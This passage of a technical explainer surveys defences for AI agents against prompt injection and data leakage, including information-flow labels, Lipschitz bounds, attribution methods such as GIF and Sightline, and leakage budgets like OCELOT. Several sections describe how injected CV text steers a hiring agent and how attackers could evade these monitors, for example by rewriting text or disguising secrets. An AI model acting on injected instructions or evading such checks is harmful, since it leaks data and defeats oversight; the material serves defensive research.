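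Muruaga tested security by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, as if the attacker controlled the model. The checks reduced the success rate of attacks that sent out data or money from between 75% and 100%, depending on the environment, to 0%. But 18 other attacks still worked, 12 of them by creating calendar events, because the user's task allowed the same type of action. The method also relies on a complete list of forbidden combinations. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

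### Label creep

Part of the loss in task success comes from label creep, the spread of restrictive labels to outputs that didn't use the labelled data. Suppose the hiring agent reads the salary ceiling to write an internal memo, then writes an interview invitation in the same conversation. The invitation doesn't use the salary ceiling, but it takes the label of the whole context, so the program won't send it to the applicant. In *Ghost in the Agent*, FIDES's tracking raised a false alarm in 94 of 140 cases in which the labelled data had not affected the action.

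Labels never become less restrictive on their own, so they hinder long tasks most. An agent that reads one web page early on may be unable to send a message or make a payment for the rest of the session. In SPA's tests, about 53% of runs ended at a label check, typically because the agent had tried to use untrusted output from one tool as input to a more sensitive one.

Strict labels also rule out tasks that require the agent to act on untrusted text, such as paying the bill described in a file, doing whatever is due on a to-do list that other people can edit, or writing to the referee named in a CV. The action in these tasks does depend on the text, so the block isn't a false alarm. Costa and colleagues found that the right sequence of actions depended on tool outputs in 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks, but only 5% of its workspace tasks.

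A fixed format can make some of these tasks possible. If the employer has a trusted list of 20 referees, the quarantined model can choose one of them. It cannot supply a new address, so the agent still cannot write to a referee who isn't on the list.

Labels spread less when the work is divided among several agents. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without a language model. They generated random tasks of 20 tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive and measured the share of calls that either introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending all messages through a central agent raised this share by about five percentage points compared with direct links. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents lowered it.

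Adding agents also helped, but it creates more links to monitor. Connecting every pair takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for twenty. No layout eliminated the problem, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a controlled way to remove labels. Their measure only approximates lost usefulness, because a real policy would allow many of the calls that carry a sensitive label.

Some newer systems keep the strict labels and help the agent work within them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that shows the main model the labels and policies so the model can plan around them. Prudentia completed more tasks than earlier systems under the same policies and needed less human oversight. *APPA* (2026) looks for a way to proceed after a call is blocked, such as completing a missing step or getting approval from someone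 authorized to give it.

Other approaches relax the labels by estimating which inputs the model actually used. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the label creep in one agent this way, but it missed a real dependence in 3.9% of episodes, so its labels are no longer a strict guarantee.

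## Limiting and estimating a network's response to part of its input

Label creep would be less of a problem if a program could measure how strongly the network responds to each input and drop the labels that don't matter. A developer can also build the network so that its response never exceeds a set size, which would limit influence without labels, votes or extra runs.

### How layer constants combine

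A function f has a Lipschitz bound of K if, for every two inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest K for which this holds.

The constant for a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix is the matrix's spectral norm, the most the matrix can stretch any input. Layers' constants multiply when one layer feeds another and add when the network adds the layers' outputs.

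Suppose a small network scores applicants from two numbers. The first layer triples the first number and halves the second, so its constant is 3. The next step replaces negative numbers with zero, which has a constant of 1. The last layer ignores the first number and doubles the second, so its constant is 2. The product of these constants is 6, so a change of size 1 in the input can move the score by at most 6. If an applicant scores 70 and the cut-off is 60, this gives a certificate that no change in the input smaller than 10/6, or about 1.67, can reverse the decision.

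The certificate is correct but far too cautious. The network halves the second number and then doubles it, so its true constant is 1, and no change smaller than 10 can alter the decision. Multiplying the constants assumes that the direction the first layer stretches most is also the one the last layer stretches most. The error can grow with depth, since 20 layers, each with a constant of 2, give a bound of about a million even if the network as a whole barely responds to changes in its input. The exact constant of a large network is computationally very hard to calculate, so researchers usually accept an upper bound of this kind.

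### Transformers with enforced bounds

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models that stayed within a bound throughout training. A standard transformer has no finite bound, because attention multiplies its inputs by one another and so responds more strongly when they are large. The researchers made three changes:

- They scaled down the scores inside attention and removed layer normalization, a step that rescales each vector and can magnify small differences.
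- They replaced the residual connection, which adds a block's output to its input. Even if the block has a constant of 1, this addition can double the bound every time. A weighted average of the input and the output keeps the bound at 1.
- After every training update, the program shrank any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a cap.

The simplest way to enforce the cap is spectral normalization, which scales down the whole matrix. A method that the researchers introduced, the spectral soft cap, mainly reduces the directions that the matrix stretches too much and leaves the others nearly unchanged. They combined both methods with Muon, a training algorithm whose updates have a known maximum size. With such updates, even ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, gives a strict cap. If an update adds at most η to a matrix's norm w and decay multiplies the norm by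 1 − λη, growth stops when

w(1 − λη) + η = w

which means w = 1/λ. A decay rate λ of 0.1 therefore caps the norm at 10.

The table shows how often the models predicted the next token correctly.

| Text and model size | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare, 2 million parameters | Below 2 | 60% |
| Internet text, 145 million parameters | 10 | 21.2% |
| Internet text, 145 million parameters | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
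| Internet text, 145 million parameters | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Internet text, unconstrained baseline | None | 39.4% |

The Shakespeare result is little evidence of how much a tight bound worsens performance on harder text. Models without a bound reached a perplexity of about 4 on Shakespeare and 27 on internet text, so Shakespeare is much easier to predict. On internet text, the model with a bound of 10 had a perplexity of 156. Matching the baseline required four times as many training tokens and a bound too large to limit anything.

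The model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ is probably much less sensitive than the bound allows. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. But this measurement comes from ordinary text and doesn't prove anything about how the model would respond to an attacker's text.

Even a bound of 10 is too loose for the hiring agent. Newhouse and colleagues measure a vector by the root mean square of its entries, and a text by its largest token vector. They cap the size of each token's vector at 1, so replacing a CV with any other text of the same length moves the input by at most 2. A bound of 10 would let a typical logit move by as much as 20, and raising one logit by 20 multiplies the odds of that token by about 485 million. For a next-token guarantee of ε = 1, no logit may move by more than 0.5, so the bound would have to be 0.25 or less.

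Judging a claimed Lipschitz constant also requires knowing how large the logits are, because dividing all the logits by 10 divides the constant by 10 but leaves the most likely token unchanged. If the program always picks that token, its decisions are as easy to change as before.

These bounds are more useful when an attacker can make only small changes to the input, such as slight changes to an image's pixels. In one of the researchers' tests, two small image classifiers were each about 45% accurate, but one had a bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. Fooling the classifier with the lower bound required larger changes to the images.

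### Single layers and weights

Lipschitz bounds can also limit the influence of one part of the network itself. Suppose a layer's input never has a length above 1, and someone changes the layer's weights, whether by rounding them to save memory or by tampering with them. If the difference between the old and new weight matrices has a spectral norm of 0.01, the layer's output changes by at most 0.01. Later layers with a combined Lipschitz bound of 10 can increase this change to at most 0.1. If their combined bound is 10²⁶⁴, the calculation gives no useful limit.

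The weighted average also limits the influence of a whole block. A 12-layer transformer has 24 blocks, two per layer, and this design gives each block's output a weight of 1/24. If no vector in the network exceeds a size of 1, as in the model with a bound of 10, replacing one block with any other that stays within the same limit changes the result at that point by at most 2/24, or 0.083.

The limit applies equally to useful and harmful layers, which helps explain the loss of accuracy. Bounding how much the network's output can change with its weights also caps the gradient of every training example, so DP-SGD could run without the clipping step.

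### Dropping documents that the answer does not need

Since tight bounds make language models much weaker, other researchers leave the model as it is and estimate what influenced one particular output. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed keeping only the labels of documents that the answer needed. Their method takes four steps:

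1. Run the model on all the documents to get an answer.
2. Remove the documents with the most restrictive labels, and measure how likely the model finds the same answer without them.
3. If perplexity rises by no more than a tolerance λ, accept the smaller set. Otherwise, keep the original label.
4. Run the model again on the accepted set, and return the new answer with the less restrictive label.

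Suppose the hiring agent asks whether a certificate requires a supervised exam and finds an official page and an untrusted forum post. Given both sources, the model assigns the one-token answer "yes" a probability of 90% (a perplexity of 1.11). Given only the official page, it assigns 85% (a perplexity of 1.18). If λ is 0.1, the program discards the forum post and its label. If the probability had fallen to 40% (a perplexity of 2.5), the answer would have stayed untrusted.

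The last step makes the method safe because the program never returns the first answer under the better label. The text it returns therefore cannot contain anything from the discarded documents, even if one of them contains a prompt injection. A wrong estimate in the second step can make the answer worse but cannot give it a false label.

The choice between the two answers still depends on all the documents. With two labels, this choice can reveal up to one bit about the confidential documents, much as CaMeL's retries can. An untrusted document can also block a trusted answer by changing the first answer.

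With two labels, the method needs one extra check and one extra run. In the worst case, every document has its own label, and the number of combinations doubles with each added document. In a test with 14 such documents per question, and so 16,384 combinations, the method found exactly the right combinations for 86% of the questions.

It did less well on news articles. With a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it improved the label in 57% of the cases where improvement was possible. In 23% of those improved cases, it dropped a document that the reference answer needed. In a test with agents, Siddiqui and colleagues report a less restrictive label than the baseline in more than 85% of cases, but that test had only 40 conversations.

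### Geometric Information Flow

Removing documents doesn't show which sentence in a needed document influenced the answer. Geometric Information Flow (GIF), the method Štorek and colleagues propose, can score a single sentence or token. It estimates how much the next token would reveal about small random changes in the vectors that represent the passage, called its embedding:

1. Add random noise with a small variance τ to each number in the passage's embedding.
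2. Multiply the noise by the Jacobian, J. This table lists how fast each number in the model's hidden state responds to each number in the embedding.
3. Multiply the result by the output matrix, W, to get the change in the logits.
4. Weight the change by F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the list of next-token probabilities. This matrix, called the Fisher information, gives more weight to changes that move the probabilities.

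The four steps combine into one matrix, M = JᵀWᵀFWJ. Its eigenvalues, λᵢ, show how visible the noise is in each direction, and the score is

½ Σᵢ log₂(1 + τλᵢ)

Štorek and colleagues prove that the mutual information between the noise and the next token is at most this score plus an error that shrinks faster than τ. They checked the proof with Lean, the proof assistant Garby and colleagues also used.

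Suppose an embedding has just one number, the only possible tokens are ADVANCE and REJECT, and raising the number by 1 widens the gap between the two logits by 2. M is then 2² × p(1 − p), where p is the probability of ADVANCE. When p is 88%, M is 0.42, and with τ = 0.01 the score is 0.003 bits.

In the researchers' hiring example, the sentence injected into the CV had a flow of 82 bits into the recommendation, compared with 27 for the employer's instructions and 16 for the neutral text. By this measure, the injected sentence affected the recommendation about three times as much as the employer's instructions did. The figures are useful for comparing passages, but they depend on the size of the noise and don't mean that the recommendation reveals 82 bits about the CV. A single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most 16.6 bits.

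Calculating M exactly would take thousands of backward passes through the model for each output token. GIF instead sends a few random vectors through the network and back to estimate the sum of the eigenvalues, which is enough for an upper bound on the score. In a test on 150 output tokens, even the coarsest estimate ranked the input tokens in nearly the same order as the exact calculation, with a correlation of 0.96. The size of the score is harder to estimate. Keeping the error within 10% with 99% confidence takes 402 passes, according to the formula for the estimator's guarantee.

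According to the abstract, GIF has near-perfect recall, meaning that it finds almost every violation, without a second model to judge its results. But for the main results on GIF alone, the researchers calculated what share of the k highest-scoring input tokens for each tool call belonged to the known injection or private data. They then measured how often this share was higher in a run with a violation than in a run without one, rather than measuring recall. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows averages over six models for GIF and for RTBAS, an earlier attention-based method.

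| Benchmark | GIF, k = 5 | GIF, k = 50 | RTBAS, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 75% | 91% | 84% |
| MSB (prompt injection) | 84% | 92% | 76% |
| AgentDAM (leaks of private data) | 64% | 75% | 57% |

These results are good for prompt injection and modest for leaks, but recall was not near-perfect. The test also relied on knowing which tokens were malicious or private. An employer can mark the whole CV as untrusted, but a high score would then show only that the CV influenced the decision, which it should.

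The cost savings are clearer. Scoring a sample of runs with GIF cost $16 per model on average, compared with $148 for asking GPT-5.5 to identify the influential tokens. Štorek and colleagues also used GIF to choose up to three passages per tool call for a second model to judge. This cut the tokens the second model processed by 59% to 73% on the two prompt-injection benchmarks. With three passages, the small model Qwen 3 8B detected violations about as well as GPT-5.5 did with the full record, at less than an eightieth of the cost.

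GIF needs access to a model's internals, but it can use those of a different model. When Qwen 3 0.6B stood in for GPT-OSS-120B, a model 200 times its size, detection scores changed by less than one percentage point.

### Attention with a calibrated threshold

*Sightline* uses attention weights instead of gradients. In a transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information from one token's position to another. *Sightline* proves that if an attention head at position t attends to position s with weight a, the head's output at t responds to a small change at s by at most a × c, where c depends on the head's matrices and its input vectors. If no later position attends to a passage, a small change in the passage cannot reach the output.

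On its own, this theorem rarely justifies dropping a label, because attention weights are usually small but not zero. A high weight doesn't prove that the model used the passage either. A head can attend to a passage and then multiply its vector by zero, or a second head can cancel the effect of the first. *Sightline* therefore learns from examples which patterns of attention indicate use:

1. Run the model once over the recorded prompt and answer.
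2. For every head, record the average and highest attention that the answer gives to the passage, and the passage's share of all the attention given to the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, this produces 3,456 numbers.
3. Combine the numbers into one score with a logistic regression, a simple statistical model fitted to calls in which the correct answer is known.
4. Drop the passage's label if the score falls below a threshold.

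The program sets the threshold by conformal calibration. It draws one passage that actually affected the output from each of n groups of calls. To miss at most a fraction α of such passages, it sets the threshold at the k-th lowest of their scores, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 1,000 groups and α = 1%, k is 10. If a new passage comes from the same source as these, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,001. With fewer than 99 groups at the same α, k is zero and the program cannot drop any labels.

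The main test used prompts from 2,103 families of open-source programs, where a family is a program and its copies. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs were spurious dependencies, meaning they didn't affect the output. The next table shows the percentage of these that each method removed when set to miss about 1% of the real dependencies. "Other programs" means that the threshold came from a separate collection of programs.

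| Model | *Sightline* | *Sightline*, other programs | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6% | 56.2% | 29.4% |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 58.5% | 54.4% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 61.6% | 60.1% | 37.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 43.9% | 43.8% | 26.8% |

Nemotron has the lowest figure, but it isn't a pure transformer. Half of its layers move information between positions using an operation other than attention, and *Sightline* examines only its four attention layers.

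Because most inputs affected the output, these percentages correspond to only about 5% to 9% of all labels. The benefit is greater in an agent whose context contains a lot of irrelevant text.

The 1% figure also depends on how the researchers decided which dependencies were real, which was by the majority judgment of three large models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1. On a sample of 200 cases, two of the researchers agreed with the models about as well as the models agreed with one another. As a more objective check, the researchers planted unique names and numbers in prompts. *Sightline* detected all 476 cases in which the planted value appeared in the output.

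Analysing each call took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds, while GIF took 7 to 14 times as long. As with GIF, another model can substitute for one whose internals are inaccessible.

### Confident outputs

*Sightline* also presents a proof that gradient-based scores shrink when the model is confident. If the most likely token has a probability of p, the sum of the eigenvalues that GIF estimates is at most

2(1 − p) × ‖WJ‖²

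where ‖WJ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of WJ. In the two-token example, raising the probability of ADVANCE from 88% to 99.9% lowers M from 0.42 to 0.004. A stronger injection that makes the model more certain could therefore receive a lower score. Such certainty is common, as Qwen3-8B left less than 1% of the probability to other tokens in about a fifth of its outputs.

*Sightline*'s own comparison supports this prediction. On the most confident fifth of outputs, the researchers measured how often a passage that affected the output scored higher than one that didn't. *Sightline* ranked them correctly 91% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The original GIF did so 49% to 65% of the time, and a version adapted to add up scores over 32 tokens did so 63% to 75% of the time.

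These results are compatible with the claim of near-perfect recall because the two papers test different uses of a score. Štorek and colleagues rank tokens within the same tool call. Every input token's score for a given output token uses the same probabilities, so high confidence lowers all the scores together and largely preserves their order. *Sightline* needs one threshold that works across many calls. A passage that determines a confident answer may score lower than an irrelevant passage does for an uncertain answer. A threshold low enough to catch the confident cases removes almost nothing. When calibrated to miss 1% of real dependencies, the original version of GIF removed at most 3.6% of the spurious ones.

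Both sets of results come from the developers of the winning method, and *Sightline*'s researchers wrote their own version of GIF. But the mathematical result doesn't depend on either implementation. The employer can reasonably use GIF to find the sentences that most influenced one recommendation, but shouldn't set a rule such as "block any action with more than 5 bits of flow from the CV".

Measuring the effect of removing a passage avoids the problem with gradients but can miss the influence of duplicated text. If a CV and a cover letter contain the same instruction, removing either one may change nothing. In a test with two extra copies of the relevant text, a removal-based method ranked the original above an irrelevant passage only 54% to 69% of the time, compared with 99% to 100% for *Sightline*. Duplicates don't make Siddiqui and colleagues' method unsafe, because it runs the model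 again without the documents it discards.

### Rewritten text and changed deployments

GIF's theorem covers tiny changes to the existing text, but an applicant can replace the text completely. In a simple example from *Sightline*, the logit of ADVANCE exceeds that of REJECT by 20u, where u is 1 for the current CV. The agent picks ADVANCE almost every time. The slope around the current text is nearly zero and M is 0.0000008, so GIF reports almost no flow. But if the applicant rewrites the CV so that u becomes −1, the agent picks REJECT almost every time, which means the CV determines the outcome.

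The theorem also gives no size for its error term at any particular amount of noise, and replacing a word is a much larger change than those the theorem covers. In one of Štorek and colleagues' examples, a user's home address did not appear in a public comment, and GIF gave the address a flow of zero. They present this as a certificate that no information flowed, but it holds only for very small changes. A different address, or no address, might still have changed the comment.

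Attention weights can mislead for the same reason. *Sightline* describes a head that gives a passage an attention weight of about two in a billion, although different text in the same place would get nearly all the attention and reverse the output. None of the real dependencies in the paper's Qwen3-8B data had attention this low, but an attacker could look for one that does.

The employer can analyse every new CV after the agent has read it, so a rewritten CV gets a new score. But *Sightline*'s 1% guarantee holds only if the new calls and the calibration calls are like random samples from the same source. If 5% of the hiring agent's real dependencies come from a kind of document missing from the calibration data, and *Sightline* misses 40% of those, the overall miss rate rises to about 3%, even if it misses only 1% of the rest. An applicant who can test CVs against a copy of the system could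 make the miss rate for a particular attack much higher.

*Sightline* kept the miss rate near 1% when the threshold came from other programs, which suggests it can handle ordinary changes in the data. In a test on AgentDojo, *Sightline* removed the labels it classified as unnecessary, and a rule that blocked sensitive actions based on untrusted data then stopped all 34 attacks. Neither test involved an attacker trying to deceive *Sightline* itself.

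The 1% miss rate is also an average. In a separate analysis with a target of 5%, *Sightline* missed 10.1% of the real dependencies in the most confident fifth of outputs. Calibrating each fifth separately, with a target of 1%, kept the miss rate below 1% in every fifth while removing 42.5% to 61.0% of the spurious dependencies. An unlucky calibration sample can also set the threshold too high, and guarding against this with 90% confidence lowers the share removed to between 33.7% and 58.0%.

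For a routine internal message, the employer might accept a 1% chance of missing a dependence. Before an action that could do serious harm, the program can use the estimate only to choose which documents to leave out, then run the model again without them. This requires another model call, but a wrong estimate then makes the answer worse without letting the untrusted text affect what it says.

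## Keeping a budget over many steps

Most of the limits so far apply to a single output, but an observer can combine many outputs. Suppose the hiring agent holds a four-digit code that unlocks a skills test, and only shortlisted applicants should receive it. If all 10,000 codes are equally likely, an applicant's first guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct, and the code holds log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. If each e-mail from the agent has a capacity of at most half a bit, one e-mail can raise that chance to at most about 1.4 in 10,000. The next table shows how this limit grows with more e-mails.

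| E-mails | Total capacity in bits | Highest chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.014% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.08% |
| 13 | 6.5 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 10 | 10% |
| 26 | 13 | 82% |
| 27 | 13.5 | 100% |

Recovering the code with certainty takes at least 27 e-mails. A total budget of 10 bits leaves 3.3 bits unrevealed, but it still allows a correct first guess about 10% of the time. The employer should base the budget on the chance of a correct first guess it can accept. By the accuracy formula given earlier, a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 allows a budget of 3.3 bits, or six e-mails.

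### When capacities add up

The table relies on a rule that Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, derive from a more general theorem. The min-entropy capacity of two answers about the same secret is at most the sum of their separate capacities. For answers y₁ and y₂ and a secret x,

Σ max_x P(y₁ | x) P(y₂ | x) ≤ [Σ max_x P(y₁ | x)] × [Σ max_x P(y₂ | x)]

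where the sum on the left runs over all pairs of answers. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

The rule assumes that the answers are independent once the secret is fixed. Suppose the agent puts a random four-digit number in one e-mail and the last four digits of that number plus the code in the next. Each e-mail alone reveals nothing about the code, but together they reveal all of it. The employer can avoid this problem by limiting the capacity of each answer given everything the agent has already sent. The rule then holds even if the applicant chooses each question after reading the earlier answers.

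Capacities add up in this way, but leakage calculated for one set of starting probabilities may not. The cancer test described earlier has a min-entropy leakage of zero. But if someone takes it twice and the errors are independent, two positive results make cancer 57% likely. "No cancer" is then no longer always the best guess, so the two tests together have some leakage. A budget should therefore add up capacities, which don't depend on the starting probabilities.

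The sum can be much higher than the amount actually leaked. In one example from Kawamoto and colleagues, an answer raises the chance of guessing a yes-or-no secret from 50% to 90%, and a second answer of the same kind leaves it at 90%. In another, ten answers about a secret with uneven starting probabilities leaked 0.13 bits, while their capacities added up to 4.1 bits. An agent that budgets by this sum may stop answering long before it has revealed much.

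### Composition for differential privacy

Composition theorems give the total guarantee for several private outputs. Under basic composition, k answers that each satisfy (ε, δ)-DP together satisfy (kε, kδ)-DP, even if the observer chooses each question based on earlier answers. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) notes that no smaller total ε holds for every mechanism without some extra δ.

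Advanced composition uses that extra slack. As stated in *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024), for any chosen δ′ above zero the total is

ε_total = ε √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1), with δ_total = kδ + δ′

Some answers shift the observer's odds towards the true input and others shift them away, so the shifts partly cancel. The slack δ′, which is 0.00001 in the table, covers the rare conversations in which they don't.

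| ε per answer | Answers | Basic total ε | Advanced total ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 55.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.6 |

Advanced composition helps only when there are many small steps. With an ε of 0.1 per answer, it gives the lower total from the 29th answer onwards. The employer can use whichever total is smaller. The Rényi sums behind DP-SGD and DP-Fusion's formula for a whole text are another form of the same accounting. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) reviews later theorems that give tighter totals, including one for answers that also satisfy a total-variation limit.

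Influence accumulates in the same way. A total-variation limit of 0.01 per step lets an attacker raise the chance of a harmful action from zero to 1%. If the attacker can do this in 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one harmful action is 63%.

These theorems assume that the employer fixes the ε of each answer beforehand, but an agent rarely knows how many e-mails a task will take or how much ε each will use. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced two tools for this case. A filter stops the process before the total ε exceeds a preset limit, while an odometer needs no preset limit and reports an upper bound on the total so far. According to *DDUO* (2021), choosing each ε along the way doesn't change the total under basic composition and raises it only slightly under advanced composition.

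### What the budget has to count

A budget limits leakage only through the outlets it counts. For an agent, these include:

- answers to the user and messages to other people, including refusals;
- the arguments of tool calls, such as the words of a web search;
- any reasoning that the user or an outside company can read;
- notes written to a memory that later sessions can read;
- messages to other agents.

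The employer doesn't need to count a message between two of its own agents against the budget if it counts everything the second agent later sends out. But the checker then has to look for the first agent's secret in the second agent's messages, so it has to know that the secret may be there.

Visible reasoning is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) estimated how much it adds to what an attacker learns from each query. They ran three kinds of attack on seven models from 2024 and 2025. The attacker always saw the answers, and in some tests also saw the reasoning, the token probabilities, or both.

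When attackers adapted their queries to earlier replies, the number of queries they needed was inversely proportional to the information leaked per query, so doubling the leakage halved the number of queries. On a logarithmic plot, the slopes for all seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03, where −1 is an exact inverse law. Attackers who didn't adapt gained little from the extra information. Showing the reasoning or the token probabilities leaked about half a bit more per query. Successful attacks took about a thousand queries with answers alone, about a hundred when the attacker also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen with the full reasoning.

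Kaneko and Baldwin also claim that an attacker needs at least log₂(1/e)/I queries, where e is the accepted error rate and I is the leakage per query. This can't be a minimum in every case. One truthful yes or no settles a yes-or-no question without error, but for an error rate of 1% the formula demands seven answers. Their version for K equally likely secrets is sound:

queries ≥ [(1 − e) log₂ K − 1] / I

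For the four-digit code, with a 10% error rate and half a bit per answer, this gives at least 22 answers.

The bits in this formula measure mutual information, so they can't be entered in a budget based on capacity. Smith's all-or-nothing program showed that an output with lower mutual information can still make a secret far easier to guess.

The half-bit figure is also an estimate from particular attacks, made with methods that estimate a lower bound on mutual information. The true leakage may be higher, so the figure doesn't cap how much a page of reasoning can reveal. The simplest precaution is to hide the reasoning from anyone who isn't allowed to know the secret.

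### Leakage along a chain of agents

The hiring process might use a chain of agents, in which one reads the CV, the next checks the budget and a third writes the e-mail. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study how leakage grows along such a chain. Each agent i has its own secret Sᵢ and passes an output Oᵢ to the next agent. If the mutual information between Oᵢ and Sᵢ is at most cᵢ, they prove that the final output of N agents satisfies

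I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σᵢ 2^(N−i) cᵢ

The secrets must be independent, and an earlier secret may reach a later agent only through the messages passed along the chain. With five agents and a limit of 0.1 bits each, the bound is 3.1 bits. The first agent's secret accounts for 1.6 of those bits, so Asif and Amiri recommend setting the strictest limits at the start of the chain.

The same assumptions also give a much lower bound. What the final output reveals about all the secrets can be split into two parts:

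I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) = I(O_N; S_N) + I(O_N; S₁, …, S_(N−1) | S_N)

The first part is at most c_N. The second is at most what the previous agent's output reveals about the earlier secrets, because those secrets can reach the final output only through it. Repeating this step back to the first agent gives

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N

For the five agents, this is 0.5 bits. The doubling therefore comes from a loose step in the proof, and the theorem is not evidence that leakage grows exponentially or that early agents matter more. Both bounds apply only to an observer who sees the final output but not the messages between agents.

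Asif and Amiri tested chains of two to five small models. In some chains, they trained the agents with a penalty on the estimated leakage of each agent's own secret. The table gives results for a seven-billion-parameter model on medical questions, without and with the penalty. "Secrets protected" is the share of cases in which an attacker failed to infer the secret.

| Agents | Average leakage per agent | Secrets protected | Correct answers |
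|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 → 0.06 | 42% → 81% | 95% → 89% |
| 3 | 0.70 → 0.08 | 33% → 78% | 93% → 87% |
| 4 | 0.90 → 0.10 | 26% → 74% | 90% → 84% |
| 5 | 1.05 → 0.14 | 21% → 70% | 87% → 81% |

The penalty greatly reduced leakage but lowered accuracy by six percentage points. The experiment doesn't confirm the theorem, although the paper presents it as support. The theorem concerns the total leakage from the final output when each agent's leakage has a fixed limit. The experiment measured the average leakage of the individual agents, which rose in longer chains.

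### A ledger that refuses to overspend

Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, describe a program that enforces a leakage budget on an agent's messages. It works as follows:

1. A small local model marks the sensitive parts of a message and proposes a less revealing version. It can leave a part unchanged, make it less precise, replace it with a template, black it out or remove it.
2. A checker written as ordinary code compares the proposal with a rulebook for that kind of task. If the model left a required part unlabelled, the checker treats it as highly sensitive.
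3. The checker looks up a cost in bits for each part, adds the costs and multiplies the total by a weight for the recipient. The weight is 1 for a service that the task requires, 2 for a partly trusted recipient and 4 for a hostile one.
4. A ledger adds this cost to the total so far. If the new total is within the budget, the program records the cost and sends the message. Otherwise it tries a less revealing version.

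In the paper's example, an agent with a budget of 4 bits books a flight. Searching for fares reveals no personal details and uses none of the budget. Giving the airline the passenger's legal name uses 1.2 bits and the date of birth 1.4, which leaves 1.4 bits. Sending the same two details to a hostile website would use 10.4 bits, so the ledger would block it.

Xie and Li ran OCELOT five times on each of 4,517 scenarios from five benchmarks and report no overruns in the 22,585 runs. For the amounts recorded in the ledger, this result was guaranteed, because the total starts at zero and the ledger accepts a new amount only if the sum stays within the budget. The proof needs no assumption about the model, so it would hold even if an attacker controlled the model's output.

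The ledger would stay within its budget even if every leakage estimate were wrong. If it counted zero bits for revealing the salary ceiling, the agent could send the ceiling to everyone without exceeding the budget. The estimates in the flight example are placeholders, but they show how easily this could happen. A date of birth within a 50-year range has about 18,000 possible values. If they are equally likely, revealing the full date leaks about 14 bits, ten times the estimate in the example.

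OCELOT uses experiments to set how much it actually deducts from the budget for each kind of altered text. Two language models try to infer the secret from the text, and the deduction is an upper estimate of how much their best guess improves. When Xie and Li measured the leakage, the deduction was large enough in 96.6% of releases against the models used to set it, but in only 92.1% against two stronger models. At the lower rate, if the errors were independent, more than half of conversations with ten releases would include at least one deduction that was too small. The average shortfall was only 0.06 bits, and a safety margin raised the 92.1% to 95.3%. A stronger opponent, or one with unusual background knowledge, could still infer more than the deduction covers.

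The labels can fail too. Attackers who disguised a secret or spread it over several phrases got a wrong label past the checker in 1.7% of attempts. The abstract's claim that a manipulated model never causes "silent leakage" is therefore too strong.

The next table compares systems on the main benchmark of 500 synthetic tasks. The monitor, AGENTDAM, estimates the leakage of each message but doesn't block any. The last column gives the overrun rate the paper reports for each system against a common limit of 4 bits.

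| System | Average leakage in bits | Tasks completed | Overruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCELOT | 0.31 | 91.3% | 0% |
| OCELOT, fixed rules instead of a model | 1.07 | 81.9% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 0.52 | 62.3% | 0% |
| Monitor with a ledger | 1.42 | 78.4% | 7.2% |
| Monitor alone | 2.84 | 89.8% | 52.6% |

Adding a ledger to the monitor sharply reduced its overruns but didn't eliminate them, because the monitor's estimates were sometimes too low. OCELOT's advantage also comes from being able to send a less precise version, while the other systems can only send or block.

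Across the five benchmarks, OCELOT leaked 0.27 to 0.49 bits on average and completed 89% to 93% of tasks. On 200 tasks that people wrote and labelled, it leaked 0.61 bits and completed 85.4%. These leakage figures exclude information disclosed to required services, such as the airline. All the tests come from OCELOT's developers, who built the main benchmark with the same rulebooks that the checker uses. The system added 18.3% to the running time and used 1.4 times as many tokens.

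### Colluding recipients and new sessions

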